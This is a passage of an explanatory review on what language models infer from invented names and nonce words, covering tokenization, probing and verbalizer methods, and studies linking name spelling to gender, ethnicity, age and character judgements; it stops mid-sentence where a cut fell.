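# What invented names and nonce words tell a language model before it learns anything about them

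## Invented names, subword tokens and probes

An invented name is made up for a story or an experiment and has no known bearer. A nonce word is a made-up word with no established meaning, such as "wug". Researchers who study language models (neural networks that continue a text by predicting its next piece) use both because whatever a model later associates with them should have come from the experiment.

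Real names are unsuitable for these experiments because a model may already associate them with facts about other people. *The Face of a Character Called Gmork* (Bragoni and Cassani, 2024) gives the example of "Karen", which has become a byword for obnoxious behaviour. Suppose an experimenter trains a model on the biography of a fictitious Karen who shouts at waiters, then finds rudeness represented in the model's internal states. She cannot tell whether it came from the biography or from what the model had already learned about other Karens. Calling the character Gmork removes the second possibility.

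Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes. A model that had not been trained on the dataset still named the right country with an accuracy of 0.36. Li and colleagues had recombined real names and chosen attributes that fitted them socially, so the name was enough for a fair guess. When they shuffled the attributes among the personas, accuracy fell to 0.02. Shuffling changes who comes from where but not how many personas come from each country, so accuracy would have stayed about the same if the model had only been guessing common countries.

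A name's surface form is its written string. A surface prior is a model's tendency to assign some attributes a higher probability than others based on the surface form alone, before it is given any information about the name's bearer. A learned association is a link between a name and an attribute that the model acquired from the experiment's own training data or prompt. The 0.36 comes from a surface prior. Li and colleagues wanted to study learned associations, but a correct answer alone doesn't show which of the two produced it.

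### From string to activation

A language model takes in text as subword tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) examined four models with vocabularies ranging from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a training text. It then applies the same merges, in the same order of priority, to any new text. These merges usually join a frequent word into a single token, but they run out early for an unseen name and leave it in fragments.

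The tokenizer of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which Bragoni and Cassani used to produce portraits from names, splits "Gmork" into "g", "mor" and "k". These splits are based on letter statistics, not sound or meaning, and small changes in spelling or spacing can move them. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, list some splits by the tokenizer of the GPT models: "dictionary" after a space is one token, "dictionary" without the space is "d" and "ictionary", and the misspelling "dicionary" is "d", "icion" and "ary". An invented name may therefore be split differently at the start of a line than in the middle of a sentence.

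Next, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each piece. Training adjusted the vector for "mor" every time that token occurred, whatever word it was part of. The vector therefore reflects those words, even if "Gmork" never appeared in the training data. They may not be the words a human reader would guess. If "morbid" is common enough to have its own token, its occurrences trained the vector for "morbid", not the one for "mor".

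The model's layers then combine the pieces. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called its activation, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the vectors of other tokens. In most current language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The activation at "g" therefore holds no information about "mor", while the activation at "k" can reflect the whole name, so researchers often read the activation at a name's last token. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, cite earlier findings that models assemble a word of several tokens at its last token in the early and middle layers, while information about the separate pieces fades there. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes a similar process for words fed in one character at a time, in which attention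 among the characters of a word in the early layers combines them into a representation of that word. Both findings concern words the model has already learned. The model has no stored word to recover for "Gmork", so whatever the layers assemble presumably comes from the three pieces and the real words they resemble.

### What the vectors hold about spelling

All of this matters only if a token's vector holds information about the token's letters, which the model never receives as input. To test whether it does, Kaushal and Mahowald trained a small neural network for each letter of the alphabet to decide, from a token's vector alone, whether the token contains that letter. Half the test tokens contained the letter, and tokens with the same dictionary form were never split between training and test. For GPT-J, an open model, they reported an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against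 false alarms) of 93.70, compared with 48.36 for random vectors.

The effect holds up, but it is smaller than the headline figure. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the figure appears to describe only the letter z. Over the whole alphabet, they measured an accuracy of 88.0% for GPT-J. Some of that came from token length, since longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. With lengths matched, GPT-J's accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 75.5% for the older GPT-2, 67.1% for BERT and 50% for guessing.

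Sato and Sasano also studied how token vectors come to hold information about spelling, by training small models on altered text. In one version they replaced every token with a fixed random string. The grammar and meaning of the sentences stayed intact, but words that looked alike no longer had anything else in common. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 53.8%. In another version they scrambled every letter afresh, which destroys the language, and accuracy was still 58.2% because the tokenizer's merge rules leave traces. The first result is more relevant to names. Vectors gain part of their spelling information through meaning. For example, "slip", "slide" and "slope" share their first letters and also a sense, so they end up near one another. A made-up name built from the same pieces as real words therefore probably carries some of their meaning along with their spelling.

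It is less settled how much the vectors hold beyond a token's first letter. Hiraoka and Inui used classifiers to identify the letter at each position from the vectors alone. The classifiers found the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of four models, and did worse with each later position. When the model was spelling the token out, its middle and upper layers reconstructed the remaining letters. Acharya and colleagues placed words in a plain statement (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence*) and read the activations of the word's own tokens in 16 open models. They could read the first, last and most frequent letter in all 16, and 73% of the signal for the last letter was already in the token vectors, before the first layer. Asking for a letter added a second signal in the late layers, and only this second signal grew with model size.

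These two results seem to conflict. Hiraoka and Inui say that a linear classifier could not get letters out of the token vectors at all, yet Acharya and colleagues used a linear one. A limitation that Acharya and colleagues state may explain part of the difference. They tested on words kept out of training, but a test word could end in the same token as a training word. For example, the last token of "Gmork" is "k", so a classifier trained on other words ending in that token can give the last letter without any knowledge of spelling.

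Activations also carry some information about how a name sounds. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) tested models trained only on text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token vectors explained 18% of the variance in words' syllable counts, and the activations a fifth of the way through the layers explained 71%. Classifiers could also tell rhyming pairs from non-rhyming ones about 80% of the time, even though Liao and Shi had excluded rhymes with the same last three letters. Putting slashes between letters, so that the tokenizer treats each one separately, mostly improved accuracy (from 72.4% to 83.9% in the middle of GPT-neo), so ordinary subword splits seem to lose some information about sound. The syllable test used common English words, and results may well be worse for invented names that the tokenizer breaks into fragments.

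### What a surface prior is not

Memory of a name's bearer is the easiest thing to confuse with a surface prior, as "Gmork" shows. Bragoni and Cassani preferred made-up names from published fiction to names coined for their study, and Gmork is a wolf-like creature in Michael Ende's *The Neverending Story*. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, so if it makes Gmork look menacing, the cause may be the letters or pictures of the wolf. Testing a similar name that nobody has used, such as "Gmorp", would help to separate the two, because an expectation based on spelling should largely carry over to the new name, while a memory of the wolf should not. By the strict definition, "Gmork" is an invented name only for a model whose training data never mentioned the character.

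How familiar a string is, meaning how often it occurred in training, is separate from how much it suggests. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, searched GPT-2's training text and found that the model coins words that do not occur there, among them "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". As a whole string, "Swissified" had zero familiarity, but almost anyone could work out what it means. Frequency also doesn't make spelling easier to recover. Kaushal and Mahowald found that GPT-J's vectors for frequent tokens revealed their letters no better than those for rare tokens, and if anything slightly worse.

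The sentence around a name also matters. "Mrs Gmork" indicates a gender that "Gmork" does not, because of the title rather than the spelling. Even without titles or pronouns, the sentence has some effect. When Acharya and colleagues changed the words before a test word from *The word* to *In the word*, their accuracy at reading its last letter changed by 0.02 to 0.05, though the test word was split exactly as before. The prompt that Bragoni and Cassani used, "a face of a character called", already implies a face and a story. Since no carrier sentence is quite neutral, it is sensible to compare names within the same one.

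### Grades of invention

Experimenters have four options for a made-up name or word, ordered roughly by how much of the real language is left in the string.

- They can recombine real parts, as Li and colleagues did for PersonaQA, or as GPT-2 did with "Swissified". The whole is new and each part keeps its usual company.
- They can alter a real name by a letter or two. To the eye little has changed. To the tokenizer a great deal may have: "dictionary" and "dicionary" share no piece except the "d". Any resemblance to the original then has to come back through what the vectors hold about letters.
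- They can string together pronounceable syllables, as in "Arobynn", or "Thexyx Lexum" from a later version of PersonaQA. No familiar name is inside, but the patterns of letters and sounds remain. Gmork belongs here, if only just, since English words do not begin with "gm".
- They can draw letters at random and get something like "gkaswd", the kind of string that Sato and Sasano put in place of real words. Even this breaks into tokens, and each token has its vector.

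The version of PersonaQA with wholly invented names does not prove that the third grade is safe. The untrained model scored 0.00 on all six attributes, but Li and colleagues had invented the attributes along with the names, and no model can guess a made-up country. The model would have scored zero whether or not "Thexyx" sounds foreign, male, or old.

### Probes, held-out names and verbalizers

To find out what an activation contains, researchers most often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. A linear probe is the simplest sort. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. For an attribute with two values,

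p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model as it was. Researchers like probes this simple because a powerful one could work the answer out for itself, and its success would then reveal little about the activation.

A probe could still memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on held-out names, which it wasn't trained on. In their largest set of invented people, Li and colleagues trained the probe on 160 personas and tested it on 40. The language model had learned about all 200, but the probe had to learn from the 160 how a given favourite food shows in an activation, then recognise it in people it had no labels for. Liao and Shi added a second check by training the same probes on random vectors, where accuracy on rhymes stayed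 close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both checks detect memorising but miss a probe that relies on spelling, because "mor" can appear in both training and held-out names, and real activations contain the spelling while random vectors don't.

A verbalizer does the same job as a probe, but in words: it is a second language model that receives activations from the first and describes what they contain or answers questions about them. A result from either a probe or a verbalizer is called a read-out. Li and colleagues studied two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the second model as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and needs no extra training if both models are the same. Latent Interpretation Tuning passes the activations of every token at one layer to a model already trained to answer questions about such activations.

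A verbalizer gives a name's surface form a second way to affect the result. Li and colleagues showed that a separately trained model can reconstruct the input text with high fidelity from a full set of activations, so the activations contain the name itself. The verbalizer is also a language model with its own surface priors. If it describes Gmork as a large and unfriendly man, the first model may have learned that in the experiment or inferred it from the spelling. Or the first model may have supplied only "g", "mor" and "k", and the verbalizer inferred the description from them.

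## Gender, nationality and ethnicity in invented names

"Gmork" can suggest a man only if real men's and women's names differ in regular ways, and if a reader or a model applies those patterns to an unfamiliar name. Both conditions hold for English speakers, and researchers had measured the patterns long before anyone gave an invented name to a language model.

### Gender cues that people use

Men's and women's first names in English tend to sound different, although no rule marks a name as male or female and only custom separates John from Jane. In *Elizabeth and John*, Cutler, McQueen and Robinson (1990) examined the 1,667 entries in a small Oxford dictionary of first names. Women's names were longer. Only 9.7% had one syllable, compared with 24.3% of men's names, and 29.1% had three, compared with 13.4%. About a quarter of women's names began with an unstressed syllable, as Amanda and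 Elizabeth do, but only 5.5% of men's did. Women's names also had the vowel of "Tina" in their stressed syllable more often. Among the most popular names, these differences remained after Cutler and colleagues removed those formed by adding a suffix to a man's name, such as Georgina.

In 1995, Herbert Barry and Aylene Harper combined cues of this kind into a "phonetic gender score", which Mental Floss explains in *Why have baby names become increasingly female sounding*. A name gets two points if the stress falls on the second syllable or later (Elizabeth), gets one point if the stress falls on the first of three or more syllables (Emily), and loses a point if it has only one syllable (John). The higher the total, the more female the name should sound. The rules don't depend on who bears the name, so they work equally well for the made-up "Wurshenia", which gets two points for its stress.

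A count of dictionary entries shows which cues exist, but people may not use them. Testing whether they do requires names they have never met. In *Distinctive African American Names*, Lieberson and Mikelson (1995) used unique names, which they defined as names given to no other child of the same sex and race born that year. In 1989, 29% of African American girls born in Illinois and 16% of the boys received such a name, and in the vast majority of cases the parents had made it up or adapted it from another word. Lieberson and Mikelson drew eight girls' names and eight boys' names at random from a similar list for New York State, then asked 224 people, in places such as a shopping mall and an airport, to mark each one as a girl's or a boy's.

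Respondents correctly guessed a child's sex from the name 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Black and White respondents did about equally well (67.8% and 68.5%), and neither age nor education made much difference. Respondents agreed with each other more often than they were right, with an average of 78% giving the same answer for a name. For example, 94% correctly took Lamecca for a girl, but 89% also took Chanti, a boy, for a girl. The majority was also wrong about Furelle (a boy) and Kariffe (a girl).

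Most of the guesses clearly come from the endings of ordinary names. Joshua was the only one of the hundred most common boys' names in New York that ended in an a-sound, while half of the most common names for Black girls and a third of those for White girls did. Parents followed the same pattern when they made names up. Among unique names, 51% of those for Black girls and 38% of those for White girls ended in a, compared with 8% for Black boys and 7% for White boys. It is unclear why English has this pattern, but Slepian and Galinsky (2016) mention the Latin feminine ending as one possibility.

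When people judge a name's gender by its sound, they may rely mostly on the final vowel and make little use of the stress and length differences that Cutler and colleagues counted. Williams, in a thesis on English names, asked internet users to rate names on a five-point gender scale and found that the final vowel was the only feature of a name's sound that had a significant effect.

General sound patterns don't explain all the responses to the New York names, though. About 90% of respondents took Husan for a boy, although plenty of girls' names also end in n. Lieberson and Mikelson suspect that people thought of Hasan and Hussein, in which case the cue was a resemblance to particular names rather than a general pattern. Jorell and Furelle end in the same sound, but respondents mostly took Jorell for a boy (79%) and Furelle for a girl (75%). The likely reason is Furelle's silent e, a spelling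 feature familiar from Michelle and Danielle. The comparison isn't clean, since the two names also begin differently, but it is a reason not to attribute every such effect to sound.

Cassidy, Kelly and Sharoni (1999) studied how a name's ending affects the gender people infer, without asking about gender directly, which would invite people to look for it. In their second experiment, as Duan, Li and Cai (2024) describe it in *MacBehaviour*, people completed a fragment such as "After Corla went to bed" or "After Corlak went to bed", and the researchers noted which pronoun they used. People used more feminine pronouns for names that ended in a vowel. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, later ran the test online and gave each participant only one such fragment. The share of feminine responses was 0.54 for names ending in a vowel, about an even split,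 and 0.07 for names ending in a consonant.

### Pelcra and Pelcrad

This test suits language models because they work by continuing a text. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) used 16 fragments, each with a vowel-ending and a consonant-ending version of a name, such as "Although Pelcra was sick..." and "Although Pelcrad was sick...". They gave every item 1,000 times to the February 2023 version of ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). ChatGPT used a feminine pronoun in 71% of its completions for vowel-ending names and 25% for consonant-ending ones. For Vicuna, the figures were 40% and 2%.

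Both models might have been trained on the human study, so Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis without the items that the earlier paper gives as examples, and found the same pattern. They had preregistered the experiment, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

Duan, Li and Cai then repeated the test with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and a later version of Vicuna. In one experiment, the model completed the fragments one after another in a single conversation, with its earlier sentences still in the context. In another, it completed each fragment in a separate conversation. The table gives the share of feminine pronouns in all of these tests, with the human result in the first row.

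| Who completed the fragments | Vowel-ending names | Consonant-ending names |
|---|---|---|
| People, one fragment each | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, separate conversations | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5, one long conversation | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, separate conversations | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, one long conversation | 0.38 | 0.11 |
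| Vicuna 1.5 13B, separate conversations | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B, one long conversation | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The gap between the two kinds of name has the same direction in every row, but its size varies a good deal. GPT-3.5's gap was 0.60 in separate conversations and 0.30 in a long one. Duan, Li and Cai point out that in a long conversation, the effects of earlier items may mix with those of the current one. The same could happen when one prompt introduces many invented people.

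They also took a more direct measure, recording the probability the model gave to "she" or "her" and to "he" or "his" as the next word instead of letting it write a sentence. Converted from the differences they report, the feminine share of that probability for GPT-3.5 was about 43% after vowel-ending names and 17% after consonant-ending ones, and Llama 2's figures were almost the same. By this measure, masculine pronouns were more likely after both kinds of name, though by a smaller margin after vowel-ending ones. Yet when GPT-3.5 wrote whole sentences, 68% of its pronouns for the vowel-ending names were feminine. The gender GPT-3.5 assigns to a name like Pelcra therefore depends on the method, but every method finds feminine pronouns more likely for names like Pelcra than for names like Pelcrad.

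Some pairs of names also produce a much larger gap than others. Pairs with a large gap in the separate conversations tended to have a large one in the probabilities too, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. Duan, Li and Cai call all three correlations significant, but the lowest, for Llama 2, had a p-value of 0.099 and, with only 16 pairs, could easily be chance.

These early results come from 2023 models. The figures may differ for a 2026 model, so the test would need to be rerun, which is easy to do.

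### Which cue the models use

Cai and colleagues' test doesn't establish the association between sound and gender that they describe. Pelcrad differs from Pelcra in sound, but it also has a different last letter, is one letter longer, and may break into different tokens. Any of these differences could produce the result.

Even a model that has only processed text could be using sound, since Liao and Shi could read syllable counts and rhymes from the activations of such models. It could also be using letters, since token vectors hold a lot of information about spelling. The simplest explanation is that the model has learned to associate certain tokens with women's names. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Pelcra" so that the last piece is "ra", and the same piece ends a number of rarer women's names that the tokenizer also has to split. Training would then have given "ra" a vector that favours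 "she", without the model needing to represent vowels as either sounds or letters. "Pelcrad" would end in a different token, "rad" or "d", and so would lack this association.

The results may also depend on the particular names chosen. "Corla" is one letter away from Carla, and "Steban", which Duan, Li and Cai used, is one letter short of Esteban, the Spanish form of Stephen. A model could infer the expected gender from these familiar names, as people seem to have done with Husan. Duan, Li and Cai print four pairs in full, and in three of them the consonant-ending name ends in d: Pelcrad, Hispad and Bonteed. Lieberson and Mikelson found that none of the leading girls' names in New York ended in a hard d, while seven of the leading names for Black boys and nine of those for White boys did. Part of the apparent effect of final consonants in general may therefore be due to d.

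Better-chosen names could separate some of these explanations. "Pelcrade" ends in a vowel letter but a consonant sound, while "Pelcrah" ends in a consonant letter but a vowel sound. If a model treated Pelcrade like Pelcra and Pelcrah like Pelcrad, it would be relying on the last letter. If it treated Pelcrade like Pelcrad and Pelcrah like Pelcra, that would suggest it relies on sound, or at least on longer letter patterns that go with sound. Neither result would show whether tokens matter, because the tokenizer may well split all four names differently.

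This matters mainly when an experimenter wants to remove a name's gender, not just detect it. Respelling a name changes its letters and usually its tokens but can leave its sound unchanged, so it would remove only some of these cues.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the effect inside a model. They used GPT-2-XL, which dates from 2019, and examined its neurons, the individual units whose values the model computes in each layer. For every fragment they took the pronoun that fits the name's ending as the target and the other pronoun as the distractor. Each neuron n then received a score,

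score(n) = Σᵢ aₙ(i) × ∂/∂aₙ(i) log[ pᵢ(target) / pᵢ(distractor) ],

where aₙ(i) is the neuron's value on fragment i, and the derivative gives the change in the model's preference for the target if that value rose slightly. Multiplying the two estimates how much the neuron contributes to the preference, and the sum adds this up over all the fragments. A neuron that favoured "she" after every name would score close to zero, because it would help with Pelcra and do equal harm with Pelcrad. High scores go to neurons whose effect depends on the name.

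Duan, Zhou and colleagues used one half of their material to choose the 5 and the 50 highest-scoring neurons, then tested them on the other half. With the model intact, the target's logit (a word's raw score before the model converts it into a probability) was on average 0.51 higher than the distractor's. Setting the top 5 neurons to zero reduced this gap to 0.34, and setting the top 50 to zero reduced it to 0.03. Setting 50 random neurons to zero left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.52. Doubling the values of the top 50 raised it to 1.13.

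The 0.51 is the weak point because it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053, against a threshold of 0.05). The effect was weaker still in the half used to choose the neurons (p = 0.09). Duan, Zhou and colleagues nonetheless count this among the tasks on which GPT-2-XL is human-like. The neurons chosen on some names worked as predicted on others, which is probably better evidence for a real effect than either p-value.

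The cue is still unidentified. The 50 neurons could respond to a vowel sound, to the letter a, or to tokens that often end women's names. They might also respond to the gender of names in general, not just unfamiliar ones, which a run with Mary and John would test. People match round-sounding words such as "maluma" with round shapes, but GPT-2-XL showed no sign of doing so. Its gender effect therefore more likely comes from the many names and pronouns in its training text than from a general representation of sound.

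### Ethnicity in recombined names

Ethnicity has been tested on a much larger scale, including with models from 2026. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, took the names of American voters who had stated their race when they registered, and asked language models to sort them into racial categories. The samples held equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Given a full name and a county, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly classified 83.8% of 10,000 voters in Florida and 83.5% of 10,000 in North Carolina. Leaving out the county lowered its accuracy by about one point. Leaving out the first and middle names as well lowered it by another 13 or 14 points, so those names carry a good part of the information.

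Memorization could explain a result like this, since North Carolina publishes its voter file as a free download and the model's training data may have included the lines that pair these names with a race. Dasanaike checked this in several ways, including by comparing voters who first registered in 2025, too late for the training data, with voters who had registered by 2010. Gemini classified 81.8% of the 2025 group and 84.5% of the earlier group correctly, a difference within sampling error for groups of 400.

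A more relevant check used invented voters. Dasanaike shuffled the first and middle names and the surnames within each racial category, so that no new name matched a voter in the files. Each record kept its county. The table gives the percentage that Gemini 3.0 Flash classified correctly.

| Category | North Carolina, real | North Carolina, recombined | Florida, real | Florida, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
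| White | 89.6 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| Black | 74.0 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| Hispanic | 81.2 | 84.4 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| Asian | 83.0 | 87.2 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| All | 82.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 84.2 |

Accuracy rose slightly in both states after the shuffle. If the model had been recalling whole names, accuracy would have dropped, because the shuffled names no longer belonged to anyone in the files. Some of the gain may be chance, since each category had only 500 names per state and a gain of four points is about 20 names. The shuffle may also have made the task easier. An Asian voter with an English first name and an English surname is almost impossible to classify. After shuffling, that surname is often paired with a first name like Hiroshi, and one distinctive part is usually enough to classify the name.

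Simple recall of full names therefore can't explain the result, at least for the voter files, though Dasanaike concedes that some of the recombined names may occur in other training data. But every first name and surname in the test belonged to real people, and most of them had very likely appeared many times in the model's training data in other combinations. The fact that people called Nguyen are often of Vietnamese descent, for example, concerns one existing surname. Such an association counts as a surface prior, and it would reveal the ethnicity of any persona whose name is built from real parts. The test doesn't show that the model can infer ethnicity from a name whose parts are also new, such as "Thexyx Lexum".

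### Rare surnames and letter patterns

Rare surnames come closer to that case. The standard method for guessing race in American research is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines a table of surnames with the racial make-up of places:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for all the groups still have to be scaled to add up to one. The surname table comes from the Census Bureau, which publishes only names with at least 100 bearers. Among the 20,000 voters in Dasanaike's two main samples, 2,288 had a surname that was not on the 2010 list. For these voters, BISG can use only where they live, and it got 42.9% right. Gemini got 86.5% right, slightly more than for voters with common surnames (82.6%).

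A surname with fewer than 100 bearers is presumably scarce in training text too, so Gemini probably relied on something other than familiarity with that surname. It could have used the spelling or the first name, which it was also given. Some rare surnames may also be easy to recognise. For example, two common Hispanic surnames joined by a hyphen may be too rare for the list but still look familiar. The result fits the idea that models infer ethnicity from letter patterns, but a run on the rare surnames alone, without first names or counties, would test that idea much better.

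Letter patterns can carry such information. Ethnicolr, a program that social scientists use to guess race from names, learns from labelled examples which character sequences are common in which group. Dasanaike reports that trained classifiers of this kind, including Ethnicolr, Rethnicity and NamePrism, are roughly as accurate as BISG within the United States. A program that works on characters doesn't need to find the name in a table, so it will return probabilities for "Thexyx" or even "gkaswd" as readily as for "Martinez". Those probabilities may not mean anything, because the reported accuracy is for real names, many of which resemble names in the labelled examples. Still, if a small special-purpose classifier can learn these patterns, a language model trained on far more text could have learned them too.

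Dasanaike asked Gemini to sort names from a Lebanese voter file, which is not readily available online, into the country's seven largest religious sects. Gemini was right 66.5% of the time, where guessing would give about 14%. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics. Armenian surnames very often end in "-ian", so the model would probably make the same guess about an invented surname with that ending. Greek Catholic names have grown too similar to those of other sects to offer a comparable clue.

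Other figures from the same work are weaker evidence about names. Gemini distinguished members of India's Scheduled Castes from members of its Scheduled Tribes with 99.2% accuracy, but the 131 people were politicians who had won reserved seats in the 2024 elections. The model could have recalled their group from public biographies instead of inferring it from their names.

There is less evidence about nationality in the strict sense. The best is still the untrained model's guesses at the countries of the first PersonaQA personas. Ethnicity is not a substitute for nationality, since a family called Nguyen may have lived in Texas for three generations.

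### Differences between models

Dasanaike ran the American test on 35 models, with 2,000 voters from each of four states, and 30 of the models beat standard BISG in all four. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state. Settings could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4 mini was right 73% of the time with reasoning switched off and 33% of the time with reasoning set to high, because at the high setting it labelled 91% of a balanced sample as White.

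If a model gives a wrong or useless answer when asked where an invented name such as Thexyx comes from, that doesn't prove that it has no expectations about the name. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, began with an accuracy of 7.3%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it mostly failed to give a valid answer. After Dasanaike trained it on about 1,200 names labelled by Gemini, it reached 75.7%. So few names cannot cover the surnames of American voters, so the model must have generalised, either from spelling or from what it had learned about names before this training.

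### Groups and individual bearers

The patterns above are tendencies in groups of names, so they can't establish the gender, nationality or ethnicity of any one bearer. Suppose, using Lieberson and Mikelson's percentages, that 51% of Black girls' unique names and 8% of Black boys' unique names end in a. If equal numbers of girls and boys receive unique names, the probability that a name ending in a belongs to a girl is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.08), or about 86%. Guessing "girl" from that ending would still be wrong for about one child in seven. The probability also depends on the mix of girls and boys. With nine boys for every girl, it would fall to about 41%.

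The mistakes also vary with class. Gaddis (2017) asked people which race they associated with various first names. They were less likely to see names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers choose Jalen and Nia more often, while less educated Black mothers more often choose DaShawn and Tanisha. Dasanaike found a related bias in the automatic methods. BISG misclassified Black voters as White more often in richer neighbourhoods, and so did Gemini, though outside Florida the tendency was only about half as strong. An experimenter who invents a name to sound Black may therefore also introduce an expectation about class.

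Models can also assign too high a probability to their guesses. Dasanaike compared GPT-4o's probabilities for Florida voters with how often its guesses were right. The probabilities were too high, and the average gap was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for BISG.

An invented name has no bearer, so a model can't be mistaken about Pelcra's gender before the experimenter's biography assigns one. But an experimenter can measure whether several models share an expectation before the models see a biography. Dasanaike did something similar with real names, asking three models about the same people and recording how often the models agreed. Across eight settings, from American officials to village heads in Rajasthan, agreement tracked accuracy very closely (a rank correlation of 0.98), and measuring agreement requires no correct answers. If three models all place Thexyx in the same country, the name is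 a poor choice for an experiment about nationality. Agreement can also have another cause, which needs ruling out first. Where names overlap between groups, models tend to fall back on the largest group, so they could agree about a string that suggests nothing.

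## Word meaning, age and character in nonce words

A made-up name can suggest its bearer's gender or origin, and also that the bearer is old, kind or likely to cause trouble. A nonce word can suggest a size or a sound. A made-up string can carry meaning because it contains a real word or a meaningful affix (a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less"), or because its letters and sounds resemble those of words that share a meaning.

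Bragoni and Cassani distinguish between characters' real names, such as "Adelaide", made-up names, such as "Gmork", and talking names, such as "Blackberry", which is also an ordinary word. Some strings fall between made-up and talking names. "Thexyx", from PersonaQA, contains "hex", probably by accident. Many readers won't notice, but it might still affect a model if the tokenizer makes "hex" a separate token. An experimenter can also pick a real word by mistake. The list of nonce words used in *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) includes "sprat", a small fish.

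In the test item "dis-roagly", "roagly" means nothing, but the prefix "dis-" suggests that whatever "roagly" might mean is absent or reversed. Another test item, "tepable", is less clear. It could mean "able to be tepped", or the "able" could have no meaning of its own, as in "vegetable".

A reader may expect a "glorn" to shine because it resembles English words about light, such as "glitter", "gleam" and "glow". Bragoni and Cassani describe an experiment in which Davis, Morrow and Lupyan (2019) asked people to draw made-up words. People drew a "horgous" large and a "keex" tiny, and they did better than chance at guessing which word had inspired a drawing. "Horgous" is a borderline case because it ends in a suffix, but "-ous" only marks an adjective, so the size more likely comes from a resemblance to "enormous" or "humongous".

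An experimenter can detect real words with a dictionary and affixes with a list. Resemblance to real words is harder to rule out, since almost any pronounceable string is closer to some words than to others.

### Affixes on nonce words

Truong and colleagues tested whether language models recognise negation in a word they have never seen. They attached 80 affixes to each of 11 nonce words, making 880 items. Half of the affixes were negative, like "dis-", and half were not, like "auto-". In the prompt, they explained what negation in a word is, gave "decentralize" as a word that contains it and "deserve" as one that doesn't, then asked whether the new word contains it. The table compares the models' accuracy on these items with their accuracy on real words with negative affixes, which were also hyphenated ("un-intended").

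| Model | Real words, negative affix | Nonce words, negative affix | Nonce words, other affix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.916 | 0.434 | 1.000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.956 | 0.575 | 0.991 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.948 | 0.627 | 0.964 |

GPT-4 missed the negation in more than half of the negative nonce words but detected it in over 90% of the real ones. It scored perfectly on the other affixes, but a model that always answered "no" would get the same score.

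The models' difficulty is probably smaller than the drop suggests. Every affix appears equally often in the nonce words, so a rare one such as "ef-" counts as much as "un-", which is far more common in real vocabulary. Most of the errors also came from affixes that negate only some words, including "a-", "di-" and "re-", and it is hard to say what the right answer is for a word like "re-roagly". Truong and colleagues conclude that telling whether an affix negates a word requires knowledge of the whole word, which doesn't exist for a nonce word. An affix with a steadier meaning, such as "-less", is therefore more likely to influence a model's predictions about an invented name. The three models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones may well do better.

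A negative affix could also make a name seem unpleasant. When Truong and colleagues asked Flan-T5 and Llama 2 for the sentiment of real words with negative affixes, the models too often labelled neutral words as negative. If the same happens with names, a model may treat a character called Dorless slightly more negatively than one called Dorlen. This is a guess, because they didn't test the sentiment of nonce words.

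### Age and character in fictional names

Most made-up names contain neither a word nor an affix, so anything they suggest has to come from resemblance. In *You Sound Like an Evil Young Man*, Joosse, Kuscu and Cassani (2025) collected names from children's books, young-adult books and fan fiction. They asked people to rate on a slider whether each name better suited a male or female character, an old or young one, and an evil or good one. The ratings tended to match the characters in the original stories. For example, names that people judged more suitable for an evil character tended to belong to evil characters.

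Joosse and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from text alone. They used a model that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, and also learns vectors for the short letter sequences inside words. Bragoni and Cassani, who reused the ratings and the method, give the details. The model was fastText, trained on a large collection of American English, with sequences of two to five letters. It can build a vector for "Gmork" from sequences such as "mor" and "ork", even if the whole name never occurred in the text. The gender score of a name is then

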